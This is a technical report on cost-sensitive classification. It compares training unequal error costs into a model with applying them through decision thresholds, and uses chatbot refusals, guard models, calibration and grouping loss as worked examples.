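# Training unequal error costs into a model or applying them at decision time

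## Two places to account for unequal error costs

Many automated systems sort cases into two groups, and the two kinds of error rarely have equal costs. Cost-sensitive learning is the branch of machine learning that takes this difference into account. A chatbot faces the problem whenever it receives a request that is probably harmless. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, gives the example of a user asking which common household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. Anthropic imagines 1,000 people sending that message. Most are curious or want to avoid an accident, and a few may want to hurt someone. The model cannot help the first group and refuse the second because the words are the same each time, so it needs one policy for everybody.

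Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 people mean harm (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one). Refusing everyone turns away 990 people with a legitimate question, while answering everyone helps 10 people with bad intentions. If turning away one honest user counts as 1 unit of harm and helping one of those 10 counts as 20, answering does 200 units of harm and refusing does 990, so the model should answer. If helping one of them counts as 200, answering does 2,000 units and the model should refuse. Anthropic favors answering this question, partly because the information is easy to find and useful to know. It adds that some tasks warrant refusal even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could do harm with them. By the same arithmetic, refusing at one in a million implies that one harmful answer is at least as bad as about a million needless refusals.

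A developer can account for unequal error costs during training or at decision time. Cost-weighted training makes errors on one class count for more while the model learns, through weights in the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), resampled data or unequal rewards. Decision-time adjustment leaves training unchanged. The system estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and a separate rule uses that estimate and the costs to choose an action. If the developer later changes their mind about the costs, they have to retrain a cost-weighted model, but with decision-time adjustment they only have to edit a number in the rule.

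### Scores, thresholds and errors

From here on, "positive" means harmful. A false positive is a harmless case that the system handles as harmful, such as a harmless request that a chatbot refuses or blocks. Over-refusal is the usual name for the false positives of a model tuned to refuse. A false negative is a harmful case that the system handles as harmless, such as a harmful request that a chatbot answers. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, use "positive" the same way, with cancer and a bomb in luggage as examples. The cost ratio is the number of times worse a false negative is than a false positive, which is 20 in the first calculation above and 200 in the second. For some systems, such as spam filters, the false positive is the worse error, and this report states the ratio the other way round.

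A system gives each case a score, which is higher for cases that look more harmful, and acts when the score reaches a threshold. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a filter for Bangla prompts that refuses at an unsafe score of 0.43 or more. Its developers also keep a threshold of 0.35, used with the same classifier, for deployments that need to catch more unsafe prompts. The filter refuses a prompt that scores 0.38 only at the lower threshold, though at the higher one it may still send the prompt for review.

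A larger example shows the effect of the choice of threshold. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 chemistry requests, 100 of them harmful, which is surely a higher share than any real chatbot receives. A classifier gives 750 of the requests a score of 2%, 160 a score of 10%, 40 a score of 60% and 50 a score of 90%. Those four groups contain 15, 16, 24 and 45 harmful requests, respectively.

| Block at a score of | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 900) | Total cost at a ratio of 1 | Total cost at a ratio of 20 |
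|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 45 | 5 | 60 | 1,105 |
| 60% or more | 69 | 21 | 52 | 641 |
| 10% or more | 85 | 165 | 180 | 465 |

When both errors cost the same, the 60% threshold is cheapest. At a ratio of 20 the 10% threshold is cheapest, even though it blocks nearly two harmless requests for every harmful one. (The best threshold follows from the cost ratio by a short formula, which the next section derives.)

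The ROC curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged by mistake, as the threshold moves. The table's three rows are points on one curve: 45% against 0.6%, 69% against 2.3%, and 85% against 18.3%. People often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Here the area is 0.89. The area depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so halving every score would not change it.

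But halving every score would ruin the calibration. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the cases that score 10% turn out to be harmful. The invented classifier is calibrated, since 16 of the 160 requests it scores at 10% are harmful. If only 4 of them had been harmful, a score of 10% would have meant a 2.5% chance of harm, and a threshold worked out from the error costs would have blocked requests that it should have let through. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) criticises the area under the curve, as used in medicine, for overlooking poor calibration. The measure describes how well a perfectly recalibrated version of the model would do, which may overstate how well the clinic's actual model does. Calibration alone is not enough, though. A classifier that gave all 1,000 requests a score of 10% would be perfectly calibrated,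 because 100 of them are harmful, but it could not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Putting the costs into training

Unequal error costs are simple to train into an ordinary classifier. Ling and Sheng describe one method, which keeps every harmful example and removes harmless ones in proportion to the costs. At a cost ratio of 20, the 900 harmless requests above would shrink to 45. A classifier trained on the remaining data should label more requests as harmful at the default threshold of one half. Giving each harmful example 20 times the weight is meant to have the same effect without discarding data.

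It is not always clear which approach a method uses. MetaCost, an algorithm from 1999, estimates probabilities, uses the costs to relabel the training examples, and then trains a new classifier on those labels. Ling and Sheng classify it as a thresholding method because the relabelling step applies a threshold. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out that any change in the costs requires retraining. By that practical test, MetaCost belongs with cost-weighted training.

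For a language model, the training-side route is refusal tuning, which means training the model further, with examples or rewards, to decline some requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI does this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The developers first create examples by placing the text of the safety policy in front of a prompt, recording the model's reasoning and answer, and discarding answers that a second model judges unsafe. They then train the model on the prompt without the policy, paired with the recorded reasoning and answer, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

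Rewards follow. The model produces answers, graders score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's older models earned their reward for choosing correctly between complying and refusing. The method that Yuan and colleagues introduced with GPT-5 instead grades every answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness ($h$) and for safety ($s$) and multiplies the two:

$$r = h \times s$$

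Suppose a full answer to a borderline question gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, so its reward is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A courteous refusal that offers alternatives might get 0.4 and 1, for a reward of 0.40, so training favours the full answer. If the full answer's safety grade were 0.4 instead, its reward would be 0.36 and training would favour the refusal. The grades imply some rate of exchange between the two errors, even though nobody has written down a ratio such as 20 to 1. A developer who wants a different rate has to change the grading and train again.

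The newer method also encourages partial answers, such as general guidance without the operational detail. These are hard to classify as either of the two errors, since a watered-down reply to a harmless question is something like half a false positive. The older refusal-trained models are easier to describe. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, written for general readers, describes such a model as either complying in full or refusing. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display may be preparing a holiday show or building a bomb, and the model has to pick one response for both.

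A tuned model usually has no score to threshold. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, but a refusal can begin in many ways, and none of those probabilities is the probability that the request is harmful. Counting refusals over repeated runs does not help much. A model that declines a request 95 times in 100 refuses it consistently, but that rate is not an estimate of how likely the request is to be harmful.

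Developers who want more or fewer refusals normally change the mix of training examples and retrain, according to *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024). The mix can include what the paper calls contrast data, which are harmless requests that closely resemble ones the model should refuse, paired with proper answers. The paper's main dataset has about ten refusals for every contrast example. To avoid retraining, the paper proposes putting a special marker at the start of every response during tuning, one marker for refusals and another for answers. The model then has to predict a marker before it writes anything else. A user can compare the probability of the refusal marker with any threshold, which isn't possible with most tuned models because they have no such marker.

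### Putting the costs into a separate guard

A guard model is a classifier that stands beside the language model, scores what passes through and can block it. Many guards are themselves language models that reply with the word "safe" or "unsafe". Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, show how to get a number out of such a reply. Before choosing a word, the guard computes a raw value $z$ for each candidate, and the two values convert into a probability:

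$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

With raw values of 1 for "unsafe" and 3 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is about 12%. The guard would reply "safe", but an operator with a 10% threshold would block the request.

This is harder with some guards. Wang and Li (2025) object in *OpenGuardrails* that some guards write out a structured text verdict whose underlying probabilities were never meant for thresholding. Ding and colleagues' guard outputs a score from 0 to 100 for the severity of the harm. Severity is closer to the cost in the calculation than to the probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of harm.

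Guards can read the user's request, the model's answer or both. The answer often resolves doubt about the request, since a worrying request does no damage if the reply is a refusal or a safety leaflet. *PGuard* (2026) therefore keeps separate thresholds for requests and answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reads both and updates its probability at every token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, so it also needs a rule for when to block. Blocking at the first high value would react to stray spikes, while waiting for a long run of high values would miss harmful answers that are only a few words long. It therefore blocks after two high values in a row or a single value above a stricter threshold.

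Anthropic uses this arrangement with its current models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5.2, along with the files and search results that the model reads, and can stop an answer before it starts or partway through. Many blocked requests then go to a less capable Claude model. In those cases, a false positive has a lower cost because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none, which makes a low threshold easier to justify.

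An operator can also change a guard without changing the model behind it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It accepted the many false positives it expected because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Some weeks later, it rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should catch, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier.

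That last step was training, though, not a change of threshold. So choosing a guard over refusal tuning is not quite the same as choosing decision-time adjustment over cost-weighted training. Developers can train a guard with unequal weights, and the refusal marker of Jain and colleagues gives a tuned model a threshold. The two choices tend to go together because guards usually come with a score, unlike most tuned models. Evidence about one choice applies to the other only to the extent that this pattern holds.

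### Unequal costs are not the same as rare classes

Much of the relevant research is about class imbalance, where one class is far rarer than the other. Maloof's *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* calls this "not the same problem" as unequal costs, but says similar methods can handle both. Either can occur without the other. A dataset can be half harmful and half harmless while one error costs 20 times as much as the other, or it can contain 1% harmful cases while both errors cost the same.

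In the second situation, a classifier that never blocks anything is right 99% of the time. Ling and Sheng argue that this policy, which people often take as proof that training went wrong, is often correct if the errors cost the same and the system will meet the same mix of cases in use as in training. Imbalance matters when one of those conditions fails. Margineantu, in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning?*, thinks the first condition usually fails because errors on the rare class cost more, so what looks like a problem of rarity is a problem of costs. Ling and Sheng also set aside a third difficulty, having too few harmful examples to learn from, which no choice of costs can fix.

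A change in the mix of cases needs its own correction. Suppose a guard is trained on data that is half harmful and then deployed where 1% of requests are harmful. If harmful and harmless requests otherwise look the same as before, a score of 50% in the training data corresponds to a probability of 1% in use. This correction is factual and would be needed even if both errors were equally bad, whereas the cost ratio is a judgement about how bad each error is.

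The confusion between imbalance and unequal costs persists because the remedies overlap. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) lists resampling, weighting the loss and moving the threshold as the standard remedies for imbalance, and all three are also remedies for unequal costs. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) criticizes advocates of reweighting for not explaining why imbalance is a problem. Experiments on imbalanced data are still useful evidence about unequal costs if they score the methods by a measure like total cost and give the unweighted model a properly chosen threshold. If that model is left at a threshold of one half, comparing it with a reweighted model mostly measures the effect of the threshold.

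Changing the decision threshold moves a system along its existing ROC curve. Training can change the curve itself, and perhaps also the system's calibration and its behaviour on cases unlike the training data. The empirical question is whether training with unequal costs leads to lower error costs than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold, and if so, under what conditions.

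## Proofs that changing the threshold is enough

If a classifier's probabilities are correct, training it with unequal costs gains nothing over moving its threshold. The proof uses a table of costs and some algebra, but it relies on several assumptions. Most of the disagreement about cost-weighted training is about whether those assumptions hold in practice.

### The threshold that follows from the costs

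Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful. A false positive costs $c_{FP}$, a false negative costs $c_{FN}$, and correct decisions cost nothing.

| | Request is harmless | Request is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $c_{FP}$ | 0 |
| Answer | 0 | $c_{FN}$ |

Refusing is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. The expected cost of answering is $p\,c_{FN}$. The system should refuse when refusing costs no more than answering:

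$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le p\,c_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge t^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two error costs. If the errors are equally bad, it is one half. If allowing a harmful request is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, it is 1/21, or about 4.8%, which is why the lowest-cost policy in the earlier table blocked the requests with a 10% chance of harm and allowed those with a 2% chance. *Misaligned by Design* sets the cost of missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray at 99 times the cost of a false alarm. The threshold is then 1%, so the system should report pneumonia at a probability of 1%, even though 99 of every 100 such patients do not have it.

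The household-chemicals question uses an invented figure of 1% for the share of people who mean harm. If answering one of them is 99 times as costly as refusing someone who doesn't, that 1% is exactly at the threshold, where refusing and answering have the same expected cost.

Correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general formula that includes them, and Ling and Sheng show how to reduce it to the simple one. For harmless cases, $c_{FP}$ becomes the cost of refusing minus the cost of answering. For harmful cases, $c_{FN}$ becomes the cost of answering minus the cost of refusing. The threshold formula then works as before, provided both differences are positive. If only one is positive, the same action is best for every case.

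Elkan also warns about an accounting error in the cost table of a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so the consistent figures are 0 for any refusal, a gain of 1 for a good loan and a loss of 5 for a bad one. A bank that used the original table would miscalculate its total profit but make the same decisions, because the difference between lending and refusing is 1 for a good applicant and 5 for a bad one in both versions. With either table, the bank should refuse when the probability of default reaches 1/6.

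### What weighting does to an ideal learner

Suppose a developer leaves the threshold at one half and instead gives every harmful example a weight of $w$ in training. Take a large group of requests that look identical to the model, a share $p$ of them harmful. The model has to give them all the same score $q$. With the usual logarithmic loss, its average weighted loss on the group is

$$L(q) = -\,w\,p\log q \;-\; (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

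The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens when $w\,p\,(1-q) = (1-p)\,q$. Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

*StateComp* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should compress their own history, includes this proof and adds that the second derivative is positive, so there is only one minimum. Weighting multiplies the odds of harm by $w$, so the formula is easier to read in odds. A true probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. With $w = 99$, the odds become even and the model outputs 50%.

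Dividing the odds by $w$ recovers the true probability:

$$p = \frac{q}{q + w(1-q)}$$

A weighted score of one half corresponds to a true probability of $1/(1+w)$. When $w$ is the cost ratio, this probability equals $t^*$. Training with a weight of 99 and cutting at 0.5 therefore gives the same decisions as training without weights and cutting at 0.01.

The invented classifier from the previous section, with its 1,000 chemistry requests, would report these scores after ideal weighted training:

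| Requests | Score without weights | Score with $w = 20$ | Score with $w = 99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 2% | 29% | 67% |
| 160 | 10% | 69% | 92% |
| 40 | 60% | 97% | 99.3% |
| 50 | 90% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

With a weight of 20 and a threshold of one half, the classifier blocks the last three groups, as the unweighted classifier does with a threshold of 4.8%. With a weight of 99, it blocks everything, as the unweighted classifier would with a threshold of 1%, since even the safest group has a 2% chance of harm.

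The weighted scores are no longer calibrated. Of the requests that score 69% in the third column, only 10% are harmful. Anyone who knows the weight can correct the scores with the inverse formula, but reading them directly as probabilities greatly overestimates the danger. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of training with incomplete labels, makes a related point about rebalanced data, which suit one chosen threshold and do not yield unbiased probabilities. An ideal learner would not need retraining when the costs changed. For example, an operator could use a model trained at a weight of 99 for a cost ratio of 20 by moving the threshold on the weighted scores to 83%, which is itself a decision-time adjustment.

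*Misaligned by Design* extends this result beyond two classes and the logarithmic loss to any strictly proper loss, meaning one that only the true probabilities minimize. If developers weight such a loss by the benefits of each decision, the model's best output for each class is the expected benefit of choosing that class, divided by the sum of the expected benefits over all classes. Picking the class with the highest output therefore maximizes expected benefit. The paper objects to weighting because of what real networks learn under it.

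### Why the ROC curve stays the same

The weighting formula is strictly increasing, so a request with a higher true probability $p$ always gets a higher weighted score $q$. For any threshold on $p$, some threshold on $q$ therefore blocks the same requests, which gives the same true-positive and false-positive rates. The two ROC curves coincide, and only the threshold at each point differs.

*Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification* (Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet, 2026) extends this from true probabilities to learned ones. Some learning methods converge on the true probabilities as their data grow, whatever those probabilities are. For these methods, weighted and unweighted training end up performing the same on every measure once the threshold is adjusted. Maloof found much the same in a real application, where resampling the data, moving the threshold and changing the costs all produced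 classifiers on a single ROC curve.

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* calls the curve irrelevant to choosing a threshold. The curve's two rates describe cases whose true class is known, but a decision-maker needs the probability of harm for a case whose class is unknown. That seems right, though the curve is still useful for comparing two ways of training. If both produce the same curve, any difference in error costs must come from the thresholds.

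### Elkan's theorem on rebalancing

Some learners output a label and no score, with a threshold of one half built in. Elkan's theorem shows how to make such a learner act as if it had a different threshold. If the built-in threshold is $t_0$ and the desired one is $t^*$, the developer should multiply the number of negative (harmless) training examples by

$$\frac{t^*}{1-t^*}\cdot\frac{1-t_0}{t_0}$$

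When $t_0$ is one half, the second fraction equals 1 and the first equals $c_{FP}/c_{FN}$, so the formula reduces to removing harmless examples in proportion to the costs.

The proof relies on a second theorem, about base rates, which generalizes the earlier correction for a changed mix of cases. If the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of cases within each class does not, the odds of harm change by the same factor for every case. Discarding 98 of every 99 harmless examples multiplies those odds by 99, which moves a probability of 1% to the built-in threshold of 50%. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi derive the same shift in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* If each negative example is kept with probability $\beta$, a true probability $p$ becomes $p/(p+\beta(1-p))$, which is the weighting formula with $w = 1/\beta$. The formula applies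 only if the discarded examples are chosen at random within the class, because discarding mainly harmless chemistry questions, for example, would change the distribution of harmless requests.

*mlr Tutorial* (Schiffner, Richter and colleagues, 2016), a guide to a software package, compares changing the threshold with weighting the training data, using logistic regression on the German loan data. The average cost per applicant was 0.852 with the default threshold of one half, 0.558 with the theoretical threshold of 1/6, and 0.526 with the default threshold and a weight of 5 on bad applicants. The theory predicts that the two methods will have equal costs, and the results are close. With 1,000 applicants and a single split of the data into three parts, the remaining gap is too small to favour either method.

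Elkan proves how to rebalance training data but advises against doing it with the standard learners of the time. A Bayesian classifier builds a separate model of each class and then combines them with the base rates. Rebalancing changes only the base rates, so there is little reason to expect better decisions. Naive Bayes, the most common version, treats the features of a case as independent within each class. Its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, but it tends to rank cases correctly. Elkan therefore suggests finding a good threshold by experiment, and thinks that rebalancing the data to suit a threshold of one half is unlikely to help.

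The argument is longer for decision trees, which grow by repeatedly choosing the feature that best separates the classes, using a measure of how mixed each resulting group is. Elkan proves that if this measure is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is now the share of positives in a group, the base rate does not affect the choice among features with discrete values. It does affect the choice under other common measures, but Elkan expects the effect to be small because all the measures have similar shapes.

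Sakho and colleagues study trees trained on unlimited data with one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the probability of a positive rises linearly with the feature. The unweighted tree makes its first split at 0.5. In one of their examples, 15% of cases are positive, and weighting the classes equally moves that split only to about 0.43 by their formula. Both trees can only flag everything above some value of the feature, so their results are different points on the same precision-recall curve (a relative of the ROC curve that plots the share of flagged cases that are positive against the share of positives flagged). If the trees have only one split, changing the threshold on the unweighted tree's scores cannot move its cut from 0.5 to 0.43.

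Pruning, which removes branches after the tree has grown, is far more sensitive to the balance of classes. When one class is rare, the C4.5 algorithm often prunes the whole tree down to a single label. Elkan instead leaves the tree unpruned and smooths the probability estimates at the ends of its branches. Overall, he recommends training on the data as they come, estimating probabilities and then applying the costs.

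Provost is more cautious in *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101*, objecting to studies of resampling that never tried a correct threshold but leaving open whether changing the class balance can systematically improve a classifier. Elkan's argument covers two families of learners and relies partly on other people's experiments. For learners in general, the claim is a conjecture, and experiments on spam filters have since challenged it.

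### The best use of an imperfect score

Classifiers' scores are rarely the true probabilities. The calibration curve $c(s)$ is the share of cases scoring $s$ that turn out to be positive, and replacing each score with $c(s)$ recalibrates the classifier. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that acting when $c(s) \ge t^*$ has the lowest expected cost of any rule that uses the score and nothing else about the case.

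The proof works one score at a time. A rule that uses only the score must treat all cases with the same score alike. Within such a group the average probability of harm is $c(s)$, so the earlier comparison of expected costs applies with $c(s)$ in place of $p$. A rule that picks the wrong action for the group wastes, per case,

$$(c_{FP}+c_{FN})\,\lvert c(s)-t^*\rvert$$

In the previous section's hypothetical example, 160 requests had a score of 10%, but only 4 were harmful. At a cost ratio of 20, the threshold is 4.8%, so a system using the raw score blocks all 160 requests and wrongly refuses 156 people, at a cost of 156. The calibrated probability of 2.5% is below the threshold, so a system using it would let all 160 through, at a cost of 4 × 20 = 80. Using the raw score therefore adds 76 units of cost, which matches the result from the formula.

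*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) proved earlier that no other threshold beats the theoretical one when scores are already calibrated. Perez-Lebel and colleagues add that when the calibration curve never falls as the score rises, an operator can leave the scores alone and move the threshold to the score at which $c(s)$ reaches $t^*$. For example, an ideal weighted model's calibration curve is the inverse formula, which at a weight of 99 reaches 1% at a score of 50%. Moving the threshold takes no less effort than recalibrating, since the operator has to estimate the curve either way, and if the curve dips anywhere, only recalibration works.

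Poor calibration harms a decision only when the raw score and the calibrated probability fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this with six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets, at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Their estimate of the loss from miscalibration closely tracked how much recalibration helped, with a squared correlation of 0.88. Standard measures of calibration error barely tracked this improvement, because they also include errors too far from the threshold to change any decision. Isotonic regression, a simple method that fits a non-decreasing curve to the data, improved decisions more than any of the newer recalibration methods they tried.

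The guarantee covers rules based only on the score. A rule that also used the request itself might do better, because requests with the same score can have different risks. The error from treating those requests alike is called the grouping loss, and changing the threshold does not remove it.

### What the proofs assume

Correct probabilities are the most demanding requirement. The threshold formula assumes that $p$ is correct, and the recalibration theorem requires an accurate calibration curve. In the loan example, Schiffner and colleagues found the lowest cost at a threshold of 0.11 instead of the theoretical 0.17, which may mean that the model's probabilities were somewhat off. They chose that threshold on the same predictions they used to measure its cost, so it looks a little better than it should. Finding a threshold by experiment requires only a correct ranking. The proof that weighting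 and thresholding are equivalent assumes more, namely that the learner reaches the best possible answer under both ways of training. This requires enough data and a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

The operator must also know the costs. An operator who assumes a ratio of 20 when the real one is 99 will let through every request with a chance of harm between 1% and 4.8%. The costs can vary from case to case, as long as the operator knows them. Elkan gives the example of a bank that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment at about 4%. If its probabilities are good, the bank only needs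 to set a new threshold for each payment.

The cost table has only two actions, and their costs do not depend on how often the system takes them. A chatbot that can also give a partial answer has three actions. Suppose answering a harmful request costs 20, refusing a harmless one costs 1, and a partial answer costs 4 if the request is harmful and 0.2 if it is harmless. Expected cost is lowest if the chatbot answers in full when the chance of harm is below 1.2%, answers partially up to 16.7%, and refuses above that. Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost still works, but it now requires two thresholds, and training for a single cutoff at one half provides only one.

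Finally, the cases the model scores in use must come from the same population as the training data. Elkan's base-rate theorem relaxes this requirement a little, because it can correct for a change in how common harmful requests are, though not for a change in what they look like. If people with bad intentions learn to phrase their requests like homework questions, a score that used to mean a 1% chance of harm may now mean 5%, and the operator will need new labelled data to detect the change.

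## Proofs of when changing the threshold falls short

A calibrated score is correct on average for the cases that share it, but it can be wrong about every one of them. Suppose a guard model gives each request in a group a score of 2%, when half have a true chance of harm of 0.1% and the other half 3.9%. Across the group, 2% turn out to be harmful, so the score is calibrated.

If a false negative costs 99 and a false positive costs 1, the threshold is 1%. The guard blocks the whole group at a cost of 0.98 per request, since 98% of the requests are harmless. Answering the whole group would cost 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 per request. A system that could tell the two halves apart would answer the safer half and block the riskier half. The safer half would cost 0.001 × 99 = 0.099 per request and the riskier half 0.961, for an average of 0.53. No threshold can achieve this, because every request in the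 group has the same score.

The loss of 0.45 per request also depends on the costs. Telling the halves apart matters only if the threshold lies between 0.1% and 3.9%, which corresponds to cost ratios from about 25 to 999. At a ratio of 10, the threshold is about 9%, so the system should answer both halves.

### Grouping loss and the split of regret

Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure grouping loss as the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score:

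$$GL(s) = \operatorname{Var}[\,p \mid \text{score} = s\,]$$

In the example, each half is 0.019 away from the average, so the grouping loss is 0.019², or about 0.00036.

Regret is the cost of a system's decisions minus the cost of deciding with the true probabilities. It splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

$$\text{regret} = \underbrace{\text{cost}_{\text{raw}} - \text{cost}_{\text{recalibrated}}}_{\text{calibration part}} + \underbrace{\text{cost}_{\text{recalibrated}} - \text{cost}_{\text{true}}}_{\text{grouping part}}$$

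Suppose the guard had wrongly scored the group at 0.5%. It would answer every request, at a cost of 1.98. Recalibrating the score to 2% would cut the cost by 1.00, and knowing the true probabilities would cut it by another 0.45. Even a perfect model of these requests would incur the remaining 0.53, so that part is not regret. Only more information could reduce it, such as the sender's earlier messages or the language model's draft answer.

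Better recalibration methods would improve little on isotonic regression. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that isotonic regression is competitive with every other non-decreasing transformation of the score, for all decision problems at once. No such transformation can reduce the grouping part.

The calibration part follows exactly from the calibration curve, but the same grouping loss can be costly or harmless. If about 78% of the requests had a 1% chance of harm and 22% had a 5.6% chance, the average and the variance would be the same as before. Blocking everything would then be right for both kinds of request, and there would be no regret. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore prove bounds. If $c$ is the average probability of harm in the group, the grouping part is at most

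$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(c_{FP}+c_{FN})\left(\sqrt{GL + (c-t^*)^2} - \lvert c-t^*\rvert\right)$$

In the example, the actual value is 0.45, between a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 0.57. Grouping loss causes the most regret when $c$ is at the threshold, where any amount of it causes some regret.

### Predicting whether further training will pay

An operator does not know the true probabilities and has to estimate the grouping loss from data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues did this for the hate-speech models of the previous section, using each model's embedding of a text (the list of numbers the network computes just before its final score). They sorted the texts into 15 bins by score and used a decision tree to split each bin into at most five regions by embedding. They then measured the share of hate speech in each region on separate data. If the shares differ within a bin, the model has given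 similar scores to texts that its embedding could separate. The estimate tends to be too low because the tree does not find every difference.

The researchers compared this estimate with the benefit of methods that go beyond recalibration. One was fine-tuning, which here meant refitting only the model's last layer. Others used stacking, which meant training a random forest or boosted trees on the embedding and the old score together. The estimated grouping regret had a squared correlation of about 0.5 with the extra gain over isotonic regression, compared with at most 0.1 for calibration error, the area under the ROC curve and the other usual measures. With the calibration part added, the estimate had a squared correlation of 0.83 with the whole gain from fine-tuning.

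An operator can therefore judge in advance whether fine-tuning is worthwhile. If the estimated regret is close to zero, further training would help little, and only better information about each case would improve decisions. If the regret comes mostly from miscalibration, isotonic regression is enough. If it comes mostly from grouping, fine-tuning or stacking may be worth the extra computing, though stacking boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing as isotonic regression.

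Multicalibration, which calibrates a score within many groups of cases as well as overall, is an option that takes less compute. The version in these experiments replaces each score with the share of positives in the text's bin and region, reusing the regions from the estimate. This is equivalent to giving each region its own threshold. In the opening example, a region containing the safer half would get a threshold of 2.9%, so its requests, which score 2%, would pass. A region containing the riskier half would get a threshold below zero, so the guard would block everything in it.

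With exact frequencies, this correction never does worse than recalibration. With real data, frequencies are unreliable in small regions, so the researchers applied the correction only where the estimated regret was large enough and used isotonic regression elsewhere. The correction gained less than fine-tuning or stacking. It looks most useful when the regret is modest, or when replacing a model already in service is expensive or needs a regulator's approval.

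These methods all improved the probabilities and then applied the threshold that follows from the costs, without putting the costs into training. Weighting alone would not have helped in the opening example, because a weighted model that treats the two halves alike still blocks everything.

The experiments differ considerably from refusal tuning, though. Refitting the last layer uses only distinctions the network has already learned. The extra gain was also largest at thresholds around 0.5 and smaller outside the range 0.05 to 0.95, while a cost ratio of 99 implies a threshold of 0.01.

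### A straight boundary on curved data

Grouping loss can also come from the form of the model. A misspecified model cannot represent the true probabilities, so it gives the same score to cases with different risks, however much data it is trained on. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010) proves that changing the threshold is enough for a well-specified model with unlimited data, and shows why it can fail for a misspecified one.

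Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the unweighted log loss. If some setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities, the estimate converges to that setting as the data grow. The threshold formula then gives the decisions with the lowest expected cost at every cost ratio, so the model can be fitted without using the costs.

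If no setting of the model's parameters gives the true probabilities, maximum likelihood converges to the setting that fits the labels best overall, whatever the error costs are. The setting whose decisions have the lowest cost generally depends on those error costs.

Their example has two equally common classes and two features, both normally distributed. Positive cases centre on (0.5, 0) and vary more in the first feature, with variances of 1 and 0.5. Negative cases centre on (0, 0.5) and vary more in the second feature, with variances of 0.5 and 1. Dividing one density by the other gives the true log-odds:

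$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_1^2 + x_1 - x_2^2 - x_2\right)$$

The best boundary is a curve, and changing the cost ratio changes only the cutoff for this expression. Far from the centre, a large first feature indicates a positive and a large second feature indicates a negative.

A linear classifier has to separate the cases with a straight line. When the cost of a false positive is extremely high, the best line is close to vertical and flags only cases with a high first feature. When the cost of a false negative is extremely high, the best line is close to horizontal and clears only cases with a high second feature. Maximum likelihood gives a diagonal line at every cost ratio, and changing the threshold shifts that line without rotating it.

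At a cost ratio of 9, sliding the diagonal line barely helps. With 1,000 cases, half of them positive, its best threshold reduces the cost only from 500, the cost of flagging everything, to 499. A horizontal line at $x_2 = 1.86$ reduces it to 476, because it clears 43 negatives and misses only two positives. The diagonal model's scores are perfectly calibrated in this example, so its entire excess cost is grouping regret.

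Adding the squares of the two features lets logistic regression represent the true log-odds, and changing the threshold is then enough. A developer who has to keep the linear classifier, perhaps because data are scarce, can instead use cost-weighted training, which can rotate the decision boundary.

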